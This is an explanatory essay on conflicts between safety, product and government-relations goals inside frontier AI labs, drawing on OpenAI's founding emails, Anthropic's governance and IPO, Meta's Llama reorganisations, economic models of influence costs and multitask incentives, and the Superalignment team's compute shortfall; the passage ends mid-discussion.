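# Competing priorities inside AI labs: catastrophe prevention, products and government relations

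## The three goals and how they came to share one company

Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Meta. They sell services built on their models or add the models to their existing products, and they deal with governments as both regulators and customers. They also employ people who believe advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. The field calls these outcomes existential risks, and some staff took their jobs to prevent them.

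People inside and outside the labs disagree about what happens when one organisation pursues such different aims. Some think the conflict slows a lab down, others that the commercial side wins anyway, and others that internal argument leads to better decisions. Some also claim that developers in China lose less time to these arguments because their staff mostly want to build a good model and sell access to it. The evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from unnamed employees talking to reporters or from companies with an interest in how they look, and a good deal of the evidence on OpenAI's early years comes from emails made public in a lawsuit.

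### Three groups of staff

Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some test models for dangerous abilities, and others work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. They have trouble proving their worth because nobody can count the catastrophes they prevented, so they count substitutes, such as flaws they caught before release or precautions the company adopted. They fear that the lab will build something nobody can control, perhaps with the help of their own research. But not all of them want the lab to slow down. Hao (2025), in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, describes people in the AI safety community who wanted to slow development sharply. She writes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, instead favored developing AI fast and holding back its adoption.

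Product staff turn models into services that people use and pay for, and they are judged on results every quarter. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed even by growth of about that size, and partly blamed models that users had disliked while OpenAI's newest one impressed them. Product staff fear a rival with a better model, and they also have to consider the company's bills. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months.

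Government-relations staff lobby, arrange political donations, pursue public contracts and negotiate with officials. They succeed when the lab gets laws it can accept and keeps the state as a customer. They fear what has already happened to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* recounts that President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and that government lawyers called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk to national security" in a March 2026 court filing. This third goal does not stay aligned with either of the others for long. Regulators may welcome a safety test that annoys the sales team, and researchers may leave over a military contract that brings in money.

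Few people belong wholly to one group. Amodei has warned for years about losing control of AI, and he also owns about 245 million Anthropic shares, some of them as options, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the IPO price, the holding is worth roughly $20 billion.

### What the groups have to share

The three groups have to deal with one another mainly because they depend on the same five things: compute (the capacity used to train and run models), staff time, the release date, confidential information and the company's public statements.

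Compute is the easiest shared resource to measure. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, whose job was to keep AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. The team got 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

Clashes over staff time are harder to see, because the same work can serve two goals. Hao reports that several foundations of OpenAI's business began as safety projects, including code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Many safety-minded people felt that the company had taken their work and used it for the opposite of what they wanted. The chief executive's time is also limited. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Sam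 Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to raise capital and build data centres.

OpenAI's leaders clashed over release timing in November 2023, when the board fired Altman, who was reinstated a few days later. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing*, published before the facts were known, suggested that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, may have persuaded the outside directors that Altman was deploying AI too fast.

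Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of a dispute over confidential information. Aschenbrenner says the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing a memo with the board about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. He says he shared it because he thought the directors needed to know about a weakness.

Public communication is a problem for a lab because it has to address several audiences under one name. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing for investors mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to make the company sound normal. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei spoke to the general public about the possibility of losing control over powerful systems.

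### From nonprofit to rival companies, 2015 to 2021

OpenAI's founders considered all three goals before they started the company. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, and he promised to support all regulation "aggressively". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed a board of five to rule on doubtful uses of the technology. The emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released in Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI.

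In the June email, Altman said he wanted to pay researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's startups, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He expected this to "eliminate some of the conflict", since researchers whose wealth does not depend on the product have less reason to rush its release. In November he planned a further safeguard that would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

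On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, which Google already owned, was preparing large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised the founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Hiring also shaped what the founders said about openness. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied privately that the lab should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". In March Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted answers for Wired magazine that didn't mention recruitment. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later.

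Computing costs did more than salaries to end the original arrangement. In 2017 OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota, and its researchers found that they needed far more hardware than they had planned for. That July Sutskever asked for 5,000 graphics processors, up from 600, and for a staff of 200 by January 2020, up from 55. He guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason and act at or beyond the human level. Nine days later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans to lead the world in AI. Brockman replied that OpenAI should be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date. OpenAI (2024) published these emails in a timeline while Musk was suing it, so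 it may have chosen them to support its case. Still, Brockman clearly described a mission-driven lab, a business and a state programme as successive stages of one organisation.

OpenAI created its for-profit later than Brockman had written because the founders first fought over who would own it. According to OpenAI, Musk and the other founders agreed to create it, but Musk then demanded majority equity, absolute control and the chief executive role. The others refused, and he left in February 2018.

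OpenAI adopted a charter that year. Its "merge and assist" clause said that if another developer came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and put its resources behind that developer. Very few companies have promised anything similar, since it could mean giving up the business when it might be worth most. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm inside the nonprofit, with a cap on what investors could earn, and Altman became its chief executive. Microsoft invested. The New Yorker and Tech Brew reported on notes kept by Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI. According to the notes, he had made the merge-and-assist clause his chief safety demand in the negotiations, and found as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. If this one participant's account is accurate, OpenAI's largest outside backer could stop it from keeping the charter's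 promise.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, rose to vice president of research and was a key architect of GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. He left with a group of colleagues between late 2020 and early 2021. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with six others: his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Hao writes that the founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman about how seriously to take the chance that AI would devastate civilisation, and that Amodei saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal as a danger in itself.

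After the split, both companies still had a mix of cautious and commercially minded people. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, was growing quickly and counted rogue AI among its top concerns. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research linked to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. People on its online forums urged members to take jobs at the labs that most needed watching, including OpenAI, and the newcomers refilled what she calls OpenAI's "Safety clan". After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, hundreds of people joined OpenAI, often from product, sales and marketing, as Fortune (2024) reported. They worked beside colleagues who had signed up for a noncommercial research lab. Anthropic needed compute as badly as OpenAI did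 and had to sell models to pay for it.

### Goal conflict, rivalry and disagreement over technique

A dispute inside a lab counts as a goal conflict when the parties want the organisation to achieve different things. Many disputes are about something else, and counting them all would make almost any company look divided over safety. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would have settled the dispute.

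Evidence settles disagreements over technique. In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised the field was taking so long to figure out "concepts", and suggested linking many neural networks together. Sutskever replied that several problems stood between the field and human-level AI, including learning without labelled examples and carrying knowledge from one task to another. He thought large computing clusters were worth having but less important than ideas. By June 2017, with the Dota experiments running, he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. His view of the importance of computing power had changed a lot in sixteen months, though neither man had changed his aim for the lab.

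Musk's 2017 bid for control of OpenAI looks like a rivalry that a title or a block of shares could settle, since everyone involved already agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit. OpenAI says it refused him because one man's control would have betrayed the mission, which may well be sincere but is also the explanation that makes OpenAI look best.

The merge-and-assist dispute is a clearer case of goal conflict. Amodei wanted a lab that would stop competing if a safer competitor emerged. An investor who is funding a lab to win has good reason to block that promise. No experiment or promotion would have reconciled the two positions.

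Departures from AI labs often involve both disagreements over goals and personal conflicts, and the founding of Anthropic is an example. The journalist Keach Hagey interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for the Wall Street Journal. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, she found plenty of support for the official story, that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, but also personal slights, power struggles and a sense of being overlooked, above all between Brockman and Amodei. A departure is therefore weak evidence of goal conflict unless something connects it to a decision about what the lab should do.

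Teams with similar goals can still fight over shared resources. In 2017 Sutskever repeated a story that researchers at Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, used up everyone's computing quota at DeepMind when they ran their neural networks. If the story is true, the two teams had much the same purpose but too few machines, and more machines would have solved the problem.

### Who sets the goals today

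In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors, so a charity formally has final authority over OpenAI's goals. In practice, much depends on who sits on the board, which Tech Brew, following the New Yorker, describes as filled with Altman's allies.

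Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, defines the company's public purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors have to balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The law doesn't set their relative weights, so it matters a great deal who chooses the directors.

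Anthropic has two such bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to act through the directors it elects. Employees also have a special class of share, which lets them vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, Anthropic's hiring has some effect on who controls the company.

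He also thinks that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its membership gives this view some support. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs it, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former US Federal Reserve chair. The company's board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members are the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former official of the first Trump White House, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

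Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected that some investors might value its shares lower as a result. On listing day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." His staff now have a stronger personal interest in the business than OpenAI's first researchers were meant to have. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and their proceeds depend directly on what they build.

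Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams have no such arrangement. Their parent companies earn most of their money from advertising, and special shares give Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at their companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's founders in the same tradition, although they, unlike Zuckerberg and Google's founders, share power with a trust that elects most of the board. A safety researcher at Google or Meta has to persuade executives, and ultimately the controlling shareholders. But advertising income can also let a company wait before turning research into products. Axios noted that Google had made large advances of its own before ChatGPT and kept them in the lab.

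## The view that divided goals slow a lab down

People who think divided goals slow a lab down start from the fact that hundreds of employees contribute to a single model. Some collect data, some design the network, and others run the reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Nathan Lambert, who has trained models at the nonprofit Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that each of these areas can yield some improvement, but that combining them is complex.

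A lab has limited room for improvements because it does only a few big pretraining runs a year, and a new idea has to be ready for one of them. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Lambert says that a lab can easily add people to gather data or write tests, but that adding people to make the final decisions on data and architecture seems impossible. Even on a modest project, researchers try far more than they keep. Lambert's team spent about four months of 2024 on Tülu 3, which improved existing models through further training, and evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of models.

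A change that helps a model write code may make it worse at conversation, and a lab wants whichever model does best overall. Lambert says this means shelving the work of some brilliant people.

Colleagues who share a goal can settle most choices about how to train a model by trying both options and keeping the better result. If their goals differ, they disagree about which result is better. Suppose a new training method raises a model's coding score but also makes it slightly more willing to help with dangerous requests. A product manager and a safety researcher can agree on the measurements and still want different models. They have to argue it out or ask an executive to decide, which takes time, and both have a reason to present the results selectively. If this happens often enough, a divided lab will build worse models than a united lab with the same talent and computers, or take longer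 to build them.

### Influence costs

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary companies. In 1988 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that people in organisations spend a lot of time and ingenuity trying to sway decision-makers, and that this is rational when they have a stake in a decision and know things the decision-makers don't. In a 1990 chapter, they called the resulting losses influence costs. Their definition covers what an organisation loses when people try to influence its decisions "for their private benefit", when they succeed, and when the organisation tries to control them.

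Staff lose working time to lobbying, and some hide or distort what they know, so managers make worse decisions. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending and can't separate rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for national security. Companies also adopt defensive rules that would make no sense if nobody lobbied. For instance, they may restrict communication with the people a decision affects, and then decide badly because they lack what those people know.

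An executive can't easily refuse to listen to staff who lobby, because the people with a stake in a decision are often the ones who understand it. A promise to ignore lobbying isn't credible either. Milgrom and Roberts imagine managers who promise to promote the most productive worker. But when the job opens, the managers will prefer whoever looks best qualified for it. The staff expect this, so they use work time to improve their credentials.

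Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and each spends one day in ten on internal advocacy, such as writing memos for a favourite project or lining up allies before a meeting. The lab loses the equivalent of ten full-time researchers. If the advocacy also leads the lab to choose the wrong training data, and all 100 researchers spend three months redoing the work, the lab loses 25 researcher-years to that mistake, two and a half times what it loses to advocacy in a year.

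The example may overstate the harm, because advocacy also gives executives information. Milgrom and Roberts accepted in 1988 that it can benefit an organisation. If executives learn something they need to know from half of those hours, the lab loses the work of five researchers instead of ten. A lab where everyone wanted the same thing would also still have some advocacy. If its researchers spent one day in twenty on it, divided goals would account for half of the original loss.

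Milgrom and Roberts described three remedies: an organisation can limit access to its decision-makers, change the criteria for its decisions, or pay people to spend their time differently. They concluded that a well-designed organisation would use money only as a last resort. AI labs may have reached that point. Lambert has heard that labs sometimes need to pay off a top researcher who keeps complaining that an idea was left out of the final model, though he isn't sure the story is exactly true. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, recommended giving managers less discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the employees affected but little to the organisation.

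### Meta before and after Llama 4

Meta is the obvious lab to examine for this kind of slowdown. Its research lab FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) built the first Llama model, released in February 2023. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, a separate product organisation called GenAI built all the later ones. The newsletter describes Llama 3, from April 2024, as the most competitive of these and Llama 4, from April 2025, as "deeply disappointing". Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, call the Llama 4 release disastrous.

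Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which relays the interview, reports that he had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama. Ahmad Al-Dahle, one of the managers responsible for Llama, had blamed differences between cloud services when outsiders couldn't reproduce the results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

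Meta then reorganised its AI staff repeatedly. In May 2025 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, split them between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which kept Llama. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) quoted his memo. In June Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Its source for the warning is a podcast on which Wang and Mark Zuckerberg told the story.

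Wang handpicked a group called TBD Lab ("to be determined") to build the next models. *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes the group as unusually autonomous and secretive. Zuckerberg gave it a closed-off space next to his office to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy, according to two unnamed people cited in Tan's *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (2025).

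Milgrom and Roberts describe an earlier attempt at this kind of separation that failed. In 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and meant to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston gave its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and a quarter of its exploration staff. Meta avoided that mistake by letting pay differ enormously, with some researchers offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but this caused resentment. By December 2025 Tan was reporting an "us-versus-them mentality" between Wang's recruits and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants.

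In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in its superintelligence organisation. The cuts affected FAIR, the AI product teams and the infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Wang justified the cuts in a memo to staff, saying that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). This is the economists' argument, though he didn't use their term.

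The overhaul caused its own problems. The Financial Times' *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (2025) reported that Meta had paused nearly all hiring for the new organisation earlier in the year so that its leaders could plan. LeCun, whom Meta had placed under Wang, left in November. He said that many people had already left and that more would follow.

### How much did internal politics hurt Llama?

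The reorganisations, the job cuts and LeCun's departure are well documented, but the claim that internal politics spoiled Llama 4 is much less certain. Lambert writes only that the Llama organisation is "heavily rumored" to have collapsed because of competing personal interests.

Two former employees partly support him under their own names. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who worked on Llama, wrote in an internal essay in July 2025 that hardly anyone believed in the group's mission and most people weren't sure what it was. *Meta researcher criticizes company’s AI culture in scathing essay* (2025), relaying a report by The Information, says other members of the division had complained of infighting and lack of focus. Blankevoort blamed constant performance reviews and repeated layoffs for a "culture of fear", according to NDTV.

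The fullest account is *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* (Saxe, 2026), by a security engineer who worked on Llama and left Meta in February 2026. Saxe recalls that whenever Zuckerberg announced a new priority, people rushed to join it whether or not they believed in it, then competed for the most glamorous work because it led to promotion. Saxe also says that Meta measured everything its employees did, and that many spent energy on bad metrics that made them look good.

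Saxe also learned that not competing for work could put his job at risk, an experience that would give anyone good reason to hold on to their projects next time. He had started a project that used language models to moderate content, and it grew into an organisation. He handed his part of it to colleagues because he thought good managers delegate, and soon had nothing to do. His manager began to signal that he would lose his job unless he found a new role.

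But the same culture also let Saxe get involved with Llama by reading the team's internal posts and messaging people until he could start a security project there. An economist would count the hours he spent on this as influence activity, but they led to useful security work for Meta.

The same product organisation built Llama 3, more than a year after FAIR's first Llama, and the model did well. Something other than the split between research and product must therefore have gone wrong between April 2024 and April 2025. One possible cause is the division's size, as it had grown quickly to about 2,000 people. Lambert warns that large teams create internal politics, and that projects fail when managers force in a contribution from each person or when teams push their way into the company's most important work. Another possible cause is poor technical judgement. LeCun says that the product teams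 chose safe, proven ideas over new ones from research, which even a completely united lab could do.

### Careers, techniques and budgets

Few of Meta's quarrels were about goals. The people Saxe described were competing for promotions. LeCun's main disagreement was about technique. He thinks large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, while Wang's recruits were fully committed to them. The evidence should eventually show who was right. Money also caused friction. According to Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), a summary of Tan's article, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, to fund Wang's team. Meta disputes this.

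The same reporting describes one real conflict over goals. Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to train the new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before thinking about products, according to unnamed sources whose account Sherwood News relays. Many of his researchers thought the company's executives cared only about social media.

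This dispute can't explain Llama 4, which came out before Wang arrived, but it may have affected what Meta did next. The News International's *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance* reported that in March 2026 Meta set up an applied AI engineering organisation under Bosworth to supply Wang's researchers with data and tools. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* presented the change as a demotion for Wang and relayed claims that he found Zuckerberg's control suffocating. Wang was still chief AI officer in October, so reports of his fall were at least exaggerated. By then Meta had changed course again. In August it announced that it would focus on open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run themselves. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called this another reboot of a struggling strategy.

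Existential risk plays almost no part in this history. Saxe mentions colleagues who would debate it with him, but he lists those conversations among the things he enjoyed about working at Meta. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reported in November, more than a year after the Llama 4 release, that Wang had called for the industry to rethink how it develops advanced AI.

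### Does the argument apply to safety researchers?

Meta's troubles don't show that safety researchers slow a lab down, and may even suggest the opposite. Saxe thinks personal ambition took over at Meta because the company had no mission that people believed in. He says the staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind aren't necessarily smarter but have "a stronger shared center of gravity". Lambert also names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team among the groups that seem to have a healthy training culture. Many people at these companies worry about existential risk. Both men are judging rivals largely from the outside, and a lab that is winning probably looks more united than it is. Still, someone who takes a job because they think the work matters to humanity's survival may care less about who gets the credit.

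A defender of the view can reply that any extra goal gives people something else to disagree about. A lab with n goals has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of goals that can conflict, so a lab that gave up on preventing catastrophe and kept only its product and government goals would go from three possible conflicts to one. By this reasoning, a strong safety faction at Meta would have added to the many quarrels it already had.

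The reply is partly right, but it depends on the new goal leaving everything else unchanged. If belief in the mission makes people less eager to fight over promotions, a lab could gain a new kind of dispute but have many fewer about promotions. Counting pairs also doesn't measure how much time each conflict takes.

The economists' definition of influence costs doesn't fit safety researchers very well either. A researcher who wants to delay a model because it might help someone build a weapon isn't seeking a private benefit in the usual sense, and may be giving up money by asking for the delay. But sincere people also take up meeting time, and they can be selective with evidence when they think lives are at stake. Milgrom and Roberts included honest concern for national security among the motives that Congress can't tell apart.

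Sincere disagreements may also be harder to end. A lab can pay a disappointed researcher to stop complaining about a rejected idea, but it can't pay someone to stop believing that the next model could kill people. Safety reviews let people outside the training team hold up a release. Lambert warns that if senior directors can block a model until it includes results from their own teams, "the entire system will crumble". Safety reviewers have a much better reason to block a model, but doing so still delays the training team.

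Labs can use rules to reduce the time lost to arguments over priorities. Many have a safety framework, a written policy that sets out the precautions each dangerous ability requires before training or release continues. This works much like limiting managers' discretion, as Milgrom advised. Staff who have agreed in advance which test results will stop a release have less to argue about at the deadline, though they can still argue about what the policy should say and whether a particular result meets its criteria.

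Lambert writes that training teams "need extreme isolation from other company goals" so that they can concentrate on training. If he is right, a lab with many goals can still train models quickly, as long as its training team has only one. Safety researchers would lose a good deal, because some of their work, such as learning from human feedback, has to happen during training. If they can't interrupt the training team, they also can't stop it when they see it making a dangerous mistake.

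## The view that commercial goals win and safety staff are overruled

Some former employees of AI labs say safety researchers seldom get their way. When a precaution competes with a product for people, computing power or time, they say, executives choose the product.

Jan Leike gave the best-known statement of this view. He led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and both left in the same week of May 2024. In posts on X, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The Decoder reported that he called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and thought OpenAI was long overdue in taking it seriously.

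Leike objected to how OpenAI divided its effort, but he didn't accuse anyone of ordering the release of a dangerous model. He joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, before the end of the month, so he isn't a neutral witness, though he had already given up a senior job at OpenAI.

A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation for the end of Leike's team was that OpenAI "is no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". But economists and accident researchers have each described how safety can lose priority even in a company whose leaders care about it as much as they ever did.

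### Rewarding one task takes effort from another

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their example, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In an AI lab, product work is likewise much easier to measure than safety work.

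In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into product work (e1) and safety work (e2). The lab rewards each unit of effort at the rates b1 and b2, which can include praise and promotion as well as pay. Effort also has a cost to the worker:

cost = ½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The first part means that each task gets more tiring as the worker does more of it. The second part means that work on one task also makes the other more tiring, because both use the same hours and attention. The number k, here between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this effect.

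The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. For product work this happens when b1 = e1 + k·e2, and for safety work when b2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving the two equations together gives:

e1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

Safety effort therefore depends on the reward for product work, and falls when that reward rises. With k at 0.5, the results are:

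| Product reward (b1) | Safety reward (b2) | Product effort (e1) | Safety effort (e2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

When the lab raises the product reward from 1 to 1.5, safety effort halves, even though the safety reward hasn't changed. At a product reward of 2, the worker stops doing safety work. To keep safety effort at its original level with a product reward of 1.5, the lab would have to raise the safety reward to 1.25.

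A lab with fast-growing sales is in roughly this position. Its bonuses, share price and public attention all raise the reward for product work, so its leaders have to keep raising the reward for safety just to prevent safety work from declining. They can fail to do so without changing their minds about the danger, so Lawfare's conclusion doesn't follow from the team's closure alone.

The result holds only if k is positive. If safety work makes product work easier, k is negative, and a higher reward for product work also increases safety effort. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as safety work, may be an example. The reward in the model also includes the worker's own convictions, so a researcher who fears extinction may do safety work whatever the company pays for it.

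Holmström and Milgrom suggested that an employer could weaken the rewards for tasks that are easy to measure, or give those tasks and the hard-to-measure ones to different people. A separate safety team follows the second suggestion, since its members can't earn a sales bonus by neglecting their research. But the team still needs computers, and the executives who allocate them are responsible for both safety and sales, and answer to investors for sales.

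### Drift towards accidents

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, described a slower process in his 1997 article *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured an organisation that goes bankrupt if it crosses one limit, overloads its staff if it crosses a second, and has an accident if it crosses a third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working to avoid overload. Both pressures move the organisation closer to an accident.

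People can see a budget deficit and feel exhaustion, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident. A dangerous plant has several layers of protection, so nothing happens when someone skips one. One of Rasmussen's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the disaster to decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the crew's work. Different people had made these decisions for sensible local reasons, without seeing how they would combine.

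Suppose a lab cuts a four-week safety test to three weeks because a rival is about to release a model. If nothing goes wrong, three weeks becomes normal, and at the next deadline the lab considers two. The safety researchers may agree to each cut, since the previous one did no visible harm. Nobody has overruled them, so a lab without open disputes over safety could be weakening its tests as fast as one where researchers resign in protest.

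Until an accident happens, harmful drift looks much like the sensible removal of precautions that never did any good. Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it. He doubted that wider safety margins alone would help, because people under pressure tend to use them up.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computers

The most detailed case for this view concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans, within four years. It promised that, over the same period, a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" would go to this work.

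Six unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune's AI editor that the team never received anything close to the computing power OpenAI had promised it. According to Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between the meetings. Executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish a study of using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't comment.

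It is hard to say how badly OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the company never explained whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the capacity OpenAI had in July 2023. If the team was due 5% of that amount each year and OpenAI's total capacity then tripled, the yearly share would be under 2% of the new total. The New Yorker's later figure of 1% to 2% could therefore mean that OpenAI flagrantly broke its promise or that it was roughly on schedule, depending on what the percentage measured.

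The ambiguity only partly helps OpenAI, because the team existed for about ten months and so could never have received a large final allocation of computing. OpenAI might answer that it pledged the computing to the problem rather than to one team, since it wrote in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. Checking that defence would require OpenAI's own records of how much computing it has used for alignment since July 2023.

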